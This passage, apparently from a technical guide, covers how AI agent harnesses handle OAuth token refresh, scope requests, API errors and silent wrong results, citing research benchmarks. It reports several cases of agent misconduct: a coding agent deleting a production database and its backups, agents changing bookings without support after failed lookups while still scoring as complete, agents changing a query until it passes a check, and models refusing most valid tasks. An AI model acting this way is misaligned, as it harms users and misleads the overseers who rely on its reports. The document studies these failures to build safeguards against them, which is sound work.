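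*OAuth MCPs still require daily re-auth on 3.3.30* (2026) describes a related fault in which users of version 3.3.30 had to reconnect each Cursor window separately. Staff replied that they had fixed this in changes merged between 11 and 13 May.

A "refresh succeeded" log line therefore shows only that a new token exists. A harness can avoid the May fault by reading the token from shared storage for every request instead of copying it once when the connection opens. It can also log a fingerprint of each request's token, which would reveal the use of an old token without exposing the token itself.

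### Two workers and one refresh token

Long jobs often run faster with several workers, which are copies of the agent that share the user's connections. Suppose two workers find at the same moment that their access token has expired. Both read refresh token R1 from storage. Worker A sends R1 and receives a new access token and a new refresh token, R2. Worker B then sends R1. The authorization server treats the reuse as a sign of theft and revokes R2.

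Mercer's *Claude Code MCP Unauthorized* summarises a bug report of this pattern in versions 2.1.222 and 2.1.226 of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Several copies started within seconds, one refreshed its access token, another received `invalid_grant`, and every session then needed a new sign-in. Mercer, who writes under a pen name for a company that sells agent connections, knew of no released fix and advised closing all but one session before signing in again.

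The MCP revision makes a good solution more urgent. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires authorization servers to rotate refresh tokens for programs that can't store a secret securely, but leaves each harness to coordinate its own workers.

Pleo, a business-spending company, advises developers to let one process refresh its API tokens while the others wait, and to save the new access and refresh tokens together. A shared refresher for each account can do this. A worker that gets a 401 (unauthorized) error passes the failed token to the refresher. If storage already holds a newer token, the refresher returns it. Otherwise, it refreshes once and gives the new token to every waiting worker.

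When the workers run on different servers, developers often use a lock that expires after a set time. If the worker holding the lock stalls past that time, a second worker can start refreshing too. WorkOS's *OAuth token refresh has a race condition* (2026) recommends a conditional write instead, in which the database accepts a change only if the record hasn't changed since the worker read it. The worker should use the conditional write to claim the refresh before contacting the authorization server. If it made the write only afterwards, the stored tokens would be protected, but both workers would already have sent R1.

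Some authorization servers allow a grace period during which a used refresh token still works. This also helps when the reply containing R2 gets lost. But *Implementation questions around refresh token rotation* (Sascha, 2020) quotes members of the OAuth working group who objected that a grace period makes attacks harder to detect and hides the race between workers. Nor is it a dependable substitute for a shared refresher. In *OAuth rotating tokens*, a developer on Atlassian's forum relied on a ten-minute grace period to cover simultaneous refreshes and still had tokens refused.

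### Asking for another scope

Suppose the assistant can view the consultant's bookings and now tries to change one. The airline's MCP server replies:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="bookings.change"
```

The July revision sets out a procedure called step-up authorisation for this case. The harness combines the scopes it requested before with the ones listed in the reply, and sends the user to a consent screen for the whole set. If it requested only `bookings.change`, the new token might no longer let it view bookings. Once she agrees, the harness repeats the original request. If the server still refuses after a few attempts, the harness treats the refusal as permanent. The server should list every scope the operation needs in one reply, so that she doesn't have to go through several consent screens for a single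 flight change.

WorkOS warns that developers also use "step-up" to mean something else. Under another OAuth standard, RFC 9470, a service can return a 401 with the label `insufficient_user_authentication` to require the person to prove that she is still there. A bank might do this before a large payment. A background refresh doesn't provide that proof, so the harness has to send her back to the sign-in page.

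Under the revision, a harness must store its client credentials under the authorization server that issued them, and register again if the service moves to a different one (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). It also deprecates dynamic registration, the source of the most common flaw that Zhou and colleagues found. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that these changes apply established OAuth practices to agents. Authorization remains optional in MCP, and older servers may return a 403 that doesn't name a scope. The harness then has to work out from the service's documentation whether to ask the user for more permission.

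### When a lost permission looks like a free day

A clear 401 may never reach the model. The developer of a calendar's MCP server might have written:

```
try:
    events = calendar.list("2026-12-11")
except Exception:
    events = []
return {"events": events}
```

If the token has expired, the calendar returns a 401 error, the code replaces it with an empty list, and the model receives what looks like a successful reply with no events. The model may then tell the consultant that she is free on Friday, or invent an appointment. A token with a narrow scope can have a similar effect without any error, for instance if it covers only her personal calendar and the service leaves out her work calendar.

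Tools can also disappear. In the Foundry thread, the first sign of an expired token was a failed request for the list of tools, and the Cursor log from March contains a similar failure. If the harness continues with the remaining tools, the model may have no indication that its calendar tool is missing.

The MCP server should pass the failure on, and the harness should give the model a message it can't mistake for an answer, such as "Calendar not checked: connection expired". The harness should also keep a list of the services the job needs, and stop if one of them no longer offers its tools.

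### A three-hour job

Suppose that at 14:00 the consultant asks her assistant to find a year's travel receipts in her email, match them to meetings in her calendar and submit a claim to her expenses service. Two workers share the job, which takes until 17:00. At the start:

- Her email connection has a 60-minute access token and a single-use refresh token.
- Her calendar connection has a 90-minute access token and no refresh token.
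- Her expenses connection has a 15-minute access token and a reusable refresh token, but its scope only covers viewing claims.

The harness could follow this procedure:

```
before the job:       check scopes, expiry times and refresh tokens
before each call:     if the token is about to expire, call the refresher
after a 401:          get a newer token and retry once
after another 401,
or a refused refresh: save progress, pause, ask the user
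after a scope 403:    pause, ask for the missing scope
```

The table compares a run that follows it with one in which each worker looks after its own tokens.

| Time | Event | Workers on their own | With the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The job starts | Both begin work | She reconnects the calendar with offline access and allows the agent to submit claims |
| 14:15 | First expenses token expires | Each worker refreshes | The refresher has renewed it |
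| 15:00 | Email token expires | Both send the same refresh token, and worker B loses access | One renewal serves both |
| 15:30 | Calendar token expires | Calendar lookups stop | The refresher has renewed it |
| 16:00 | Worker A's email token expires | Its refresh fails, and email work stops | One renewal serves both |
| 16:45 | The claim is ready | The expenses service returns a 403 | She approves the details, and the agent submits the claim |

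Worker A fails at 16:00, an hour after the collision that caused the failure, because the email provider revoked the refresh token but left A's new access token valid. Someone reading the log from 16:00 could easily blame the wrong event. A provider that also revokes access tokens would stop both workers at 15:00.

The expenses token alone needs at least 11 renewals during the afternoon, so the consultant couldn't reasonably handle them herself. The two consent screens at 14:00 interrupt her, but she is still at her desk. It makes sense to ask in advance for a scope that the job will certainly need, even if the agent would otherwise ask only when it needed the scope. If the calendar provider refuses to issue a refresh token, the harness can schedule all the calendar lookups before 15:30.

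Retrying after a 401 is usually safe, even for a payment, because a service normally checks the token before acting on the request. Retrying can be unsafe with an MCP server that calls several other services, because one of them may have acted before another returned the 401.

If the harness has to pause, it should save the finished matches and the failed call, then tell the consultant which account to reconnect and what work remains. The second developer in the Foundry thread built a version of this that detects the expired permission, opens a new conversation, shows the consent screen and continues the original request once the user agrees.

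## Forming requests and responding to errors the service reports

A valid token gets the assistant's request into the airline's booking system whether or not it is correct. The airline will reject a badly formed request but carry out a well-formed one even if it is a mistake, so the harness has to do much of its checking before it sends anything.

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) analysed agents' work on simulated airline and shop tasks. Each additional error in a step that changed records cut the odds of success by up to 92% on the airline tasks and up to 96% on the shop tasks. A 92% cut in the odds would lower an agent's chance of completing a task from 80% to about 24%.

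### Checking the request

The flight change could go wrong in several ways before the airline sees it. The model might call `cancel_booking`, planning to buy a new ticket, when it should call `change_flight`. It might write 11 December as 11/12/2026, which American software would read as 12 November. It might copy the reference for the consultant's other trip to Dublin, in January. Or the airline might have renamed the `date` field since the harness last fetched the tool's description.

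Time-zone errors can stay hidden for months. Manchester and Dublin both use UTC in December, so a harness that wrongly labels local times as UTC will appear to work. After the clocks go forward on 28 March 2027, it will put a 14:00 meeting in the calendar at 15:00.

A strict schema, which is a machine-readable description of the arguments a tool accepts, catches malformed requests. It can require dates in the form 2026-12-11 and a UTC offset with every time, and it can disallow unknown fields. According to Model Context Protocol's *Handling errors*, the official Python kit for MCP servers rejects an argument that breaks the schema before the tool's own code runs, and returns an error that the model can read. MCP's rules were ambiguous about whether such errors should reach the model until an accepted change, Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, specified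 that they should, so that the model can correct an invalid date without involving the user.

The January booking reference fits the schema, so the harness can catch the mistake only by looking up the booking and comparing its passenger, route and date with the consultant's request. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes two checks of this kind. The first is a prompt, given before any irreversible change, that tells the model to check whether every ID and quantity is correct and whether the action could block a later one, as cancelling a reservation would block a flight change. The second is a separate guard for shop orders, which compares the proposed change with the customer and order records the agent has already retrieved and blocks a change to the wrong order or item. The guard is probably more dependable, because a model that has misread a record may approve its own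 mistake, but the guard can't check the change against records the agent never looked up.

A preview shows what a call would do before it takes effect, as the consultant's approval prompts do. It can expose several mistakes that a schema misses, if somebody reads it.

| Mistake | Strict schema | Lookup before the change | Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Only if the arguments don't fit | Rarely | Yes, it shows a cancellation |
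| Malformed date | Yes | Not needed | Not needed |
| Wrong booking | No | Yes, the trip doesn't match | Yes, if it shows the trip and not just the reference |
| Wrong time zone | Only if the offset is missing | Sometimes | Yes, if it shows local time |
| Changed interface | Yes, if the schema is current | No | Sometimes |

If the consultant wrote "Friday" but meant Friday of the following week, these checks help only if she notices the date in the preview.

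On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the software company PocketOS's production database and backups while doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The deletion took one command and nine seconds, according to the founder's account in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. As far as anyone has reported, the command was well formed. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* quotes the agent's explanation: "I guessed instead of verifying." A model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause, but looking up the command's target first might have shown that it belonged to production.

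### Tools that take descriptions instead of IDs

*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) proposes that services build these checks into the tools they offer agents. A conventional API expects an exact ID, often a long string that a model can miscopy or invent. In the proposed design, the agent can write "downtown branch" and the service finds the record. An action can pass through six stages: searching, choosing between candidates, previewing, executing, verifying and recovering from errors. The service's replies include a confidence score, the evidence for a match and suggested next steps.

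They compared this design with a conventional API on 50 tasks in a work-order management system, using the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, for both:

| Result | Conventional API | Agent-First tools |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 32 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Errors from invented or wrong IDs | 14 | 2 |
| Successful recoveries from errors | 2 of 16 | 8 of 11 |
| Tasks that needed a person | 11 | 3 |
| Average time | 3.1 seconds | 4.6 seconds |

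Pan and Hou tested their own tools on a single system, although two human judges scored the tasks and agreed closely. With only 50 tasks, the 24-point gain in completion has a margin of error of roughly 16 points either way. The effect on task time is unclear, because the paper also reports a net saving of 1.3 seconds per task, which contradicts the averages above. Pan and Hou changed the whole interface at once, so the test can't separate the effect of previews from that of better error messages. The fall in ID errors is the easiest result to believe, since the new tools no longer require the model to supply IDs. A stronger model might make fewer such errors with the conventional API, which would shrink the gain.

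Descriptions bring their own risk of choosing the wrong record. In one of the paper's examples, "downtown branch" matches two stores with scores of 0.85 and 0.72, and the agent picks one from context. If it picks the wrong one, the service will create a valid ticket for the wrong store.

The consultant's airline is unlikely to redesign its API for her assistant, but the developer can write a wrapper around the existing API that searches for the booking, shows a preview and then sends exactly the call it previewed.

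### When the interface no longer matches its description

In *τ^τ-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) test whether AI systems can build customer-service agents. In some tasks they make the client's API differ from its documentation, for example by changing the format of requests or replies, because a production API "rarely does exactly what its contract promises".

If the airline renames `date` to `travel_date`, a strict service will reject the old name. A lenient one may ignore it and return a success code. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports this behavior with misnamed filters.

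A renamed field in a reply can also cause the harness to retry a call that succeeded. *The Tool Schema Migration That Broke Your Agent's Retries for Two Weeks* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes a search tool whose `snippet` field is renamed `excerpt`. The service answers correctly, but the harness can't find the old field, treats the problem as temporary and tries again. Every attempt fails in the same way, and for two weeks users receive apologies while the retry dashboard looks healthy. The example is not a documented incident, but the coding mistake is realistic.

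The harness can guard against this by saving a fingerprint of each tool's schema and checking it against the current schema whenever it connects. If the schema has changed for a tool that makes payments or edits bookings, the harness should pause that tool until its tests pass again.

### Matching the response to the error

Retrying is right for some errors and useless for others:

| Error | Typical code | Response |
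|---|---|---|
| Rejected argument | 400 | Correct it from the error message, then try once or twice more |
| Missing record | 404 | Search by other details, then ask the user; don't substitute a similar record |
| Rate limit (too many requests) | 429 | Wait as long as the service asks, or back off |
| Temporary outage | 503 | Repeat a lookup after a wait; before repeating a change, check whether it took effect |
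| Renamed field | 400, or 200 with the field missing | Stop, fetch the current description and alert the developer |

Correcting an argument in an API request can mean that the user's approval no longer covers it. *NOMOS* (2026) describes an airline customer who confirmed a booking that failed because of a data-format error. The agent silently retried it, but a policy gate blocked the retry, and the agent transferred the customer to a person. *NOMOS* requires separate authorisation for a retry after a failure, because a corrected request can differ from what the user approved. That seems too strict if the only correction is from 11/12/2026 to 2026-12-11. If the harness has tied the approval to specific details, it can keep that approval when only their format changes.

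For rate limits and outages, the harness should wait longer after each failure, a method called exponential backoff. Suppose the first wait is at most one second and the limit doubles each time:

```
retry:          1     2     3     4     5
longest wait:   1 s   2 s   4 s   8 s   16 s
total so far:   1 s   3 s   7 s   15 s  31 s
```

If the service lifts its limit after five seconds and every wait is the maximum length, the third retry succeeds. The harness should pick each wait at random between zero and its maximum. This is called jitter, and it lowers the average total wait to 15.5 seconds. Without it, a hundred agents that hit the limit at the same time would all retry at the same time. A 429 reply may also include a `Retry-After` value, and if that value is 20 seconds, the harness should wait at least that long.

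Only one layer of the software should retry a failed request. If the harness makes six attempts for each tool call, and the model calls the tool twice more after the first call fails, the service receives 18 requests.

During a longer outage, the harness should stop calling the service. AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* suggests blocking a tool when half its calls fail within 60 seconds, or after five timeouts in a row, and testing it again after 30 seconds. AWS also recommends separate retry settings for each tool.

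Ordinary code can handle these waits better than instructions to the model can. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) injected errors while agents read files, created an issue and wrote a report in a private installation of GitLab, a service for managing software projects. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, fully completed 21 of 48 runs with rate limits, and 46 when the harness added one automatic retry.

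Written advice had the opposite effect on the same model. In a larger comparison, Gupta gave some agents a neutral message inviting them to continue. Others received a list of unfinished steps and an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 65.7% of runs with the neutral message and 57.4% with the advice. In all 20 runs where only the neutral message led to success, the advised agent cited the rate limit and gave up, although the limit lasted five seconds at most. In later experiments, newer GPT and Claude models completed every recoverable case that Gupta observed without needing advice. However, in an earlier experiment with GPT-6.1 Sol, 17 runs succeeded only without the advice, all during bursts of server errors, and none succeeded only with it.

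### Open errors and wrong data

Agents recover far more often from an error they can see than from wrong data in a normal-looking reply. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured this with ToolMaze, a set of 400 tasks with simulated tools. They ran each task without faults and with four kinds of fault. The tool returned either an explicit error or plausible but wrong data, and the fault either cleared after one call or was permanent. To recover, an agent had to retry, find another route, or stop if no other route existed.

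The table gives recovery rates for five of the nine models and the average for all nine. The prompt warned every model that tools might fail.

| Model | Open error, temporary | Open error, permanent | Wrong data, temporary | Wrong data, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 53% | 55% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 30% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90% | 48% | 29% | 22% |
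| GLM-5.1 | 75% | 39% | 16% | 18% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 58% | 28% | 10% | 12% |
| Average of nine | 81% | 38% | 28% | 18% |

Overall, recovery was 37 percentage points lower with wrong data. The real gap may be wider, because Zhu and colleagues asked for errors that common sense could detect, such as a negative price, rather than subtler ones, such as an outdated calendar.

Permanent errors were hard partly because agents didn't stop. When a task had only one route and it failed for good, Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded correctly in 6% of cases with an ordinary prompt and 21% with the warning. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 9% to 60%. The warning helped both models, though advice had hurt GPT-4o mini in Gupta's test. The ToolMaze warning came at the start of the task, while Gupta's message arrived late and ended with permission to give up. A developer should therefore test the exact wording with the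 model they plan to use.

ToolMaze makes retrying look safer than it is because its faulty calls never reach the simulated tool, so a second attempt can't, for example, book a second flight. Some of the models tested are no longer the newest. Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size came with a gain of about 18 points in ordinary task success but only 5 in recovery, which is some reason to doubt that larger models alone will close the gap.

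### Changing a record after a failed lookup

An agent can also see an error, carry on and still finish the task. *Tracing What Agents Change When Required Information Is Missing* introduces APIFault, a test of this behaviour in Tau2-Airline, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. APIFault injects realistic faults into the lookups that a later change depends on, but leaves the task, tools, simulated customer and scoring unchanged. After the first such lookup fails, an audit checks whether each change the agent made was supported by a successful tool result or by details that the task's rules accept from the customer.

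The audit found that agents could try to recover, keep their completion score and still change bookings without support. This is possible because tests of this kind compare the final records with the expected ones. Suppose the airline's fare rules won't load, and the agent assumes that the consultant's ticket allows changes. If it guesses correctly, the booking matches the expected record, but the same guess could make the next customer lose a ticket.

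Agents can therefore score well on completion while guessing. Princeton HAL's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives its eight top-ranked agents between 0.97 and 1.00 for maintaining their accuracy under injected faults, but those scores don't measure whether each change had support. Gupta checked the steps as well as the result and found that 318 of 1,879 runs produced the correct files and issues but failed the full requirements. In 311 of them, the agent skipped required reading. Skipping it did no harm there because the prompt already contained the text to write, but a real task might depend on the reading.

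Models sometimes continue a task even after noticing that they lack information they need. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) gives examples from an arithmetic task in which a number needed for a sum was no longer in the model's context. A GPT-5.6 model gave a wrong total without comment. Claude Opus 4.6 noted that the number was missing and continued anyway.

APIFault also tested policies that made the agent stop, hand the case to a person or check the information again. These policies reduced the unsupported changes, but the agent did less on its own, passed on more cases or relied more on fallback routes. Repeating the failed lookup is worthwhile if the fault is temporary. But retries can't make an unsupported premise true, as *The Last Human Gate* (2026) points out, and at some point the agent has to stop without an answer.

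A developer can enforce that stop in the harness by listing the lookups that each change requires:

```
change_flight(QX7R2M) requires:
  booking details:   found at 10:02
  fare rules:        503 at 10:03, 503 at 10:04
decision:            hold the change
```

The assistant can tell the consultant that it couldn't read her fare rules and keep comparing Friday's flights. She may find the rules in her confirmation email. The developer has to decide in advance whether the assistant can rely on what she reports, and might allow this for a £35 change but not for cancelling a £600 ticket.

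## Detecting wrong answers that arrive marked as successful

The harness can hold a flight change when a request for the fare rules returns a 503 error, but a silent failure gives it no such signal. Suppose the consultant asks her assistant to pay everything she owes a printing company, Harrow Print. It requests that supplier's invoices from her accounting service with `status=unpaid`, but the service calls the field `payment_status`. The service ignores the filter it doesn't recognise, returns a 200 and lists all eight of Harrow's invoices, including five she has already paid.

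Every invoice in the reply is real, and if the list gives only invoice numbers and amounts, it doesn't show that the filter failed. The harness can find the mistake by sending extra queries, and must then either let the model use the result or block it.

### How often services ignore part of a request

Dip and colleagues at Genentech and Virginia Tech tested 15 public research APIs with read-only requests. They sent each API an unfiltered query, the documented filtered query, and two or three queries with plausible but wrong filter names. Ten APIs responded to at least one wrong name with a 200 status, no warning and the same result count as the unfiltered query. The other five rejected the wrong names with an error.

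| API | Correct count | Count with a misnamed filter | Times too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL (chemical compounds) | 4,225 | 2,921,148 | 691 |
| UniProtKB (proteins) | 666 | 55,460 | 83 |
| NCBI gene | 1,567 | 37,885 | 24 |
| GitHub search | 17,225 | 55,661 | 3.2 |
| iNaturalist (wildlife sightings) | 11,212 | 18,185 | 1.6 |

A chemist might well question the first of these counts. The iNaturalist count is more dangerous, because nothing about 18,185 sightings looks odd.

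Three of the APIs also ignored a correctly named filter when its value contained a typo, such as an invalid year. When the researchers asked for more records per page than a service allows, 6 of the 14 APIs they could test returned a shorter page with a 200 status and no error. An agent that asked for 500 invoices and got 100 could easily mistake them for the full set. Counting all three faults, 11 of the 15 APIs failed silently in at least one way.

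Commercial services also return wrong answers marked as successful. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sent deliberately altered requests to APIs from 27 vendors. A people-search service found 28,417 people when asked for vice presidents (`vp`) at companies with 51 to 200 employees (`51,200`). With `vice_president` instead of `vp`, it found none. With the range written as `51-200`, it found 160,884, the same number as with no range. All four replies had a 200 status and no error.

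The best predictor of a silent failure was how the vendor had published its rules. When the schema specified which values a field accepts, a bad value produced an explicit error in all 111 cases. When only the written description specified them, 44 of 61 cases failed silently. However, 110 of the 111 errors came from Monid, an intermediary that checks each request against the schema before forwarding it, so the contrast is weaker evidence of the vendors' own care than it seems. The researchers disclose ties to Monid. A developer's harness can run the same check, but only on parameters with a machine-checkable constraint. Of 721,320 parameters in public API descriptions, 15.2% had one.

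### Checking a count with two more queries

Dip and colleagues built a harness called SilentGuard that tests results while the agent works. Its main check relies on simple arithmetic. Every Harrow invoice is either unpaid or not, so the two groups must add up to all of Harrow's invoices. If N stands for the number of records the service reports, then for any conditions A and B:

```
N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)
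```

Here A is "from Harrow Print" and B is "unpaid". The harness takes the agent's query and sends the other two itself.

| Query | Service that applies the filter | Service that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Harrow, unpaid | 3 | 8 |
| Harrow, not unpaid | 5 | 8 |
| Harrow, any status | 8 | 8 |
| Sum of the first two | 8, as it should be | 16, which can't be right |

The harness can detect the fault without the true number of unpaid invoices. If the service ignores the filter, it counts every invoice twice, so the sum is wrong whenever there are any invoices.

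The agent needs to test each condition in turn. Suppose the service filters by status but ignores the supplier, and the consultant has 40 invoices, of which 12 are unpaid. Testing only the status gives 12 unpaid invoices and 28 others, which add up to the correct total of 40, even though the agent now has 12 invoices to pay instead of 3. Testing the supplier reveals the fault, because the service returns 12 unpaid invoices "from Harrow" and 12 "not from Harrow" when there are only 12 unpaid invoices in total. In a trial with six kinds of fault, testing only the last condition caught 88.0% of faulty results, and testing all of them caught 97.2%.

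The arithmetic assumes that every record falls into one of the two groups, but many databases leave a record with a blank field out of both. If one Harrow invoice had no status, a correct service could report 3 unpaid, 4 not unpaid and 8 in total, and the harness would raise a false alarm. *Constant Optimization Driven Database System Testing* (2025) describes a database-testing method that avoids this by splitting a query into records where the condition is true, where it is false and where the value is missing. SilentGuard doesn't use this three-way split. The sum can also fail if the service estimates its totals or if they change between queries. The counts added up on all 25 correct live queries that Dip and colleagues tried, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

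### Other ways to test a result

Not every service can count records or accept "not" in a query, so SilentGuard also uses other checks.

| Check | With the Harrow invoices | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Change the filter's value | Ask for `status=paid`; if the total is still eight, the filter probably did nothing | Both values may happen to have the same count |
| Compare with the published parameter list | Reject `status` before sending, and show the model the permitted names | A valid name with a mistyped value passes |
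| Read each returned record | Confirm that every invoice is Harrow's and unpaid, with no repeats | It can't reveal an invoice that the service left out |
| Apply rules learned from correct replies | Flag an invoice with a negative amount | An ordinary-looking wrong number passes |

Changing the value caught 26 of the 28 ignored filter names in the probes.

Some services help the harness detect parameters they don't recognise. FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data from the standards body HL7, generally tells servers to ignore unknown search parameters, partly because other software along the way may have added them. But it also requires servers to return the parameters they used, and requires the requesting program to check them. The program can instead ask for strict handling, which should turn an unknown parameter into an error. A payment service can also reject such a request, and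 Stripe's *Error codes* lists `parameter_unknown` for this purpose.

When a search uses an invalid field, Shopify, which runs software for online shops, ignores the query and returns everything, according to its *Search query syntax*. In *Products graphQL metafield querying can be tricky*, a developer called dartacus put a comma between two conditions where Shopify expects AND, and got 431 products instead of 1,563 with no error. Shopify does return warnings about malformed queries in a separate part of the reply, so a harness that trims replies to save space should keep that part. Shopify's *Invalid metafield queries now return errors in the GraphQL Admin API* (2026) announced that invalid filters on metafields, which are custom fields that shops and apps define, would produce an error from the October version of the API. Apps on older versions still get the wrong results.

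*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes software that learns rules from the replies in successful tasks. It keeps patterns that always held, for example that a price is positive or that the reply repeats the ID in the request. On difficult tasks in the ToolMaze test, the rules flagged 79.6% of faulty replies and 1.39% of correct ones. Detection fell to 46% on faults that someone else had modelled on reports of real incidents. The rules were useless on the wrong counts that Dip and colleagues studied, flagging 3.5% of faulty runs and 6.2% of correct ones, because a wrong count can be just as positive and well formed as a correct one.

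### Releasing, withholding or warning

SilentGuard treats a failed check differently depending on how much the failure proves:

```
every check passes:               release the result
a check fails:                    send the same query again
an exact check fails again:       withhold the value
only a learned check fails again: show the value with a warning
```

An exact check, such as the count identity, must hold on any service that applies its filters correctly, but a learned check may fail because the service has returned something unusual but true. SilentGuard estimates a learned check's false-alarm rate as 1/(n+2), where n is the number of correct replies on which the check held. With 20 such replies, the estimate is 1/22, or about 4.5%. When a learned check fails, SilentGuard withholds the value only if the estimate is 1% or less, which requires at least 98 replies. No learned check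 in the tests had more than 52, so a failure always led to a warning rather than a withheld value.

When SilentGuard withholds a count, the model receives the reply with the number removed and a note explaining why. If the model then gives a number that didn't come from a successful check, the harness rejects the answer. After two rejections, the harness returns a statement that the count can't be determined. The harness also rejects counts from looser queries, so the model can't query all of Harrow's invoices, get a consistent count of eight and present that as the number unpaid.

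### Why a warning isn't enough

Dip and colleagues built AgentOrchBench to find out which parts of this matter. In its main test, an agent queries simulated services to find how many of 400 catalogue records match two or three conditions. The service returns only a number, and in the faulty runs that number is wrong in the same way every time. The researchers ran each model on 36 tasks, twice per task, under each of six faults and without a fault.

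The table shows how often agents gave a wrong count when the service had a silent fault. The last three rows show OpenAI models from the GPT-5.6 family.

| Model | No guard | Warning | Warning, and permission to say it can't tell | Value withheld (SilentGuard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven open-weight models | 74.0% | 70.1% | 18.2% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
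| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

Most of the open-weight models reported the count despite the warning that it had failed a check. They had processed the warning. With an earlier version of it, their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. Dip and colleagues think models default to giving a number, and cite research suggesting that training and scoring reward guesses.

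With the check in place, adding a sentence to the prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" greatly reduced wrong answers, though the effect varied by model. The most cautious open model then gave no wrong answers, while the least cautious was still wrong 59% of the time. Without the check, the sentence had almost no effect because the models had no reason to doubt any particular number, and 73.3% of answers were still wrong.

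Evidence and enforcement also depend on each other. The researchers had a separate model judge each result, and varied whether it could see the extra queries and whether the harness acted on its verdict:

| What the judge saw | Wrong answers when it only advised | Wrong answers when the harness blocked flagged results |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the reply | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Those and the extra queries | 71.2% | 6.1% |

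Blocking achieved little when the judge had no evidence, because the judge couldn't tell which counts to flag. With evidence, the judge flagged 82.4% of faulty runs, but when it could only advise, agents repeated the flagged count in 77.4% of those runs. The common suggestion of adding a second model to review tool results is therefore unlikely to help much unless the reviewer has new evidence and the harness acts on its findings.

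Removing counts that fail the check also matters. In a variant of the harness that accepted only checked counts but still showed the failed ones, 8.8% of the open models' answers were wrong, and nearly 25% for the worst model. About half of those errors came from agents that kept changing the query until one passed the check, then reported that query's count.

Agents trust faulty tools in other settings too. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered web search results to include a plausible false answer. Across 14 models, agents repeated the false answer 68.0% of the time, and 56.4% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. For example, all 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named Albert II after seeing the altered results. Four larger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and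 GPT-5.4, repeated the false answer about half the time on a smaller set of questions. The models in this study had some knowledge to check the search results against, whereas an agent looking up the consultant's invoices has none.

Warnings did better in experiments by Panthi and Abdelfattah. Without blocking anything, they increased the share of ToolMaze tasks that agents completed from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. The warnings also listed other tools that could do the same step, and the gain disappeared when the researchers removed that list. A warning is useful to an agent that can get the answer elsewhere. In AgentOrchBench, the faulty service was usually wrong however the agent asked, so a warned agent could only repeat the number or decline to answer. Even there, naming possible recovery tools in the warning cut wrong answers to 37.2%.

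### Frontier models and real services

Across the three GPT-5.6 models, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%. Without a guard, Sol was wrong more often than the other two, but it was the only one for which a warning was nearly enough to prevent wrong answers. The warning made all three models less accurate on fault-free tasks, lowering their correct answers from 92.1% to 71.8% overall, while SilentGuard raised them to 98.1%.

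The researchers also told these models how to run the count check themselves. Wrong answers fell to 4.5%, but the models then got only 20.4% of the fault-free tasks right, apparently because they refused most of them. This is a good reason to put the check in ordinary code. The evidence on frontier models is more limited than the rest because all three models come from one company. Genentech's policy also prevents the release of the logs, so outsiders can't work out why Terra and Luna disregarded the warnings.

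Results were weaker on real services. Dip and colleagues gave the seven open models five counting tasks on each of nine public APIs, after replacing one filter name in the documentation with a wrong one. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% for the open models and from 57.8% to 8.9% for the GPT-5.6 models.

In one respect, results were better on the real services than on the simulated ones. The open models' correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%, so most agents recovered instead of just declining to answer. This improvement came from the published parameter list. The harness used it to block the bad request and tell the agent which names were valid, so the agent could correct its query. When the harness used the list alone, 21.0% of answers were wrong. A failed count identity proves that a number is wrong but doesn't show the agent how to get the right one.

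Most of the remaining errors came from four services, including NCBI and UniProt, where the agent writes the filter inside a line of search text. A parameter list doesn't cover the contents of that line. Adding the count identity would have caught only 8 of the 60 wrong answers the researchers replayed. In 38 cases, the agent had written a query that was consistent but meant something else, such as one using plain keywords in place of a field.

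Wrong parameter values were harder to recover from than wrong parameter names. When the documentation for iNaturalist gave dates as day/month/year, a format the service silently ignores, the parameter list didn't reveal the error and every answer was wrong. With SilentGuard, which also changed the filter's value to see whether the count changed, 20.0% of answers were wrong, but only 2.9% were right. In the rest, the agent said it couldn't tell.

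### What the checks miss and what they cost

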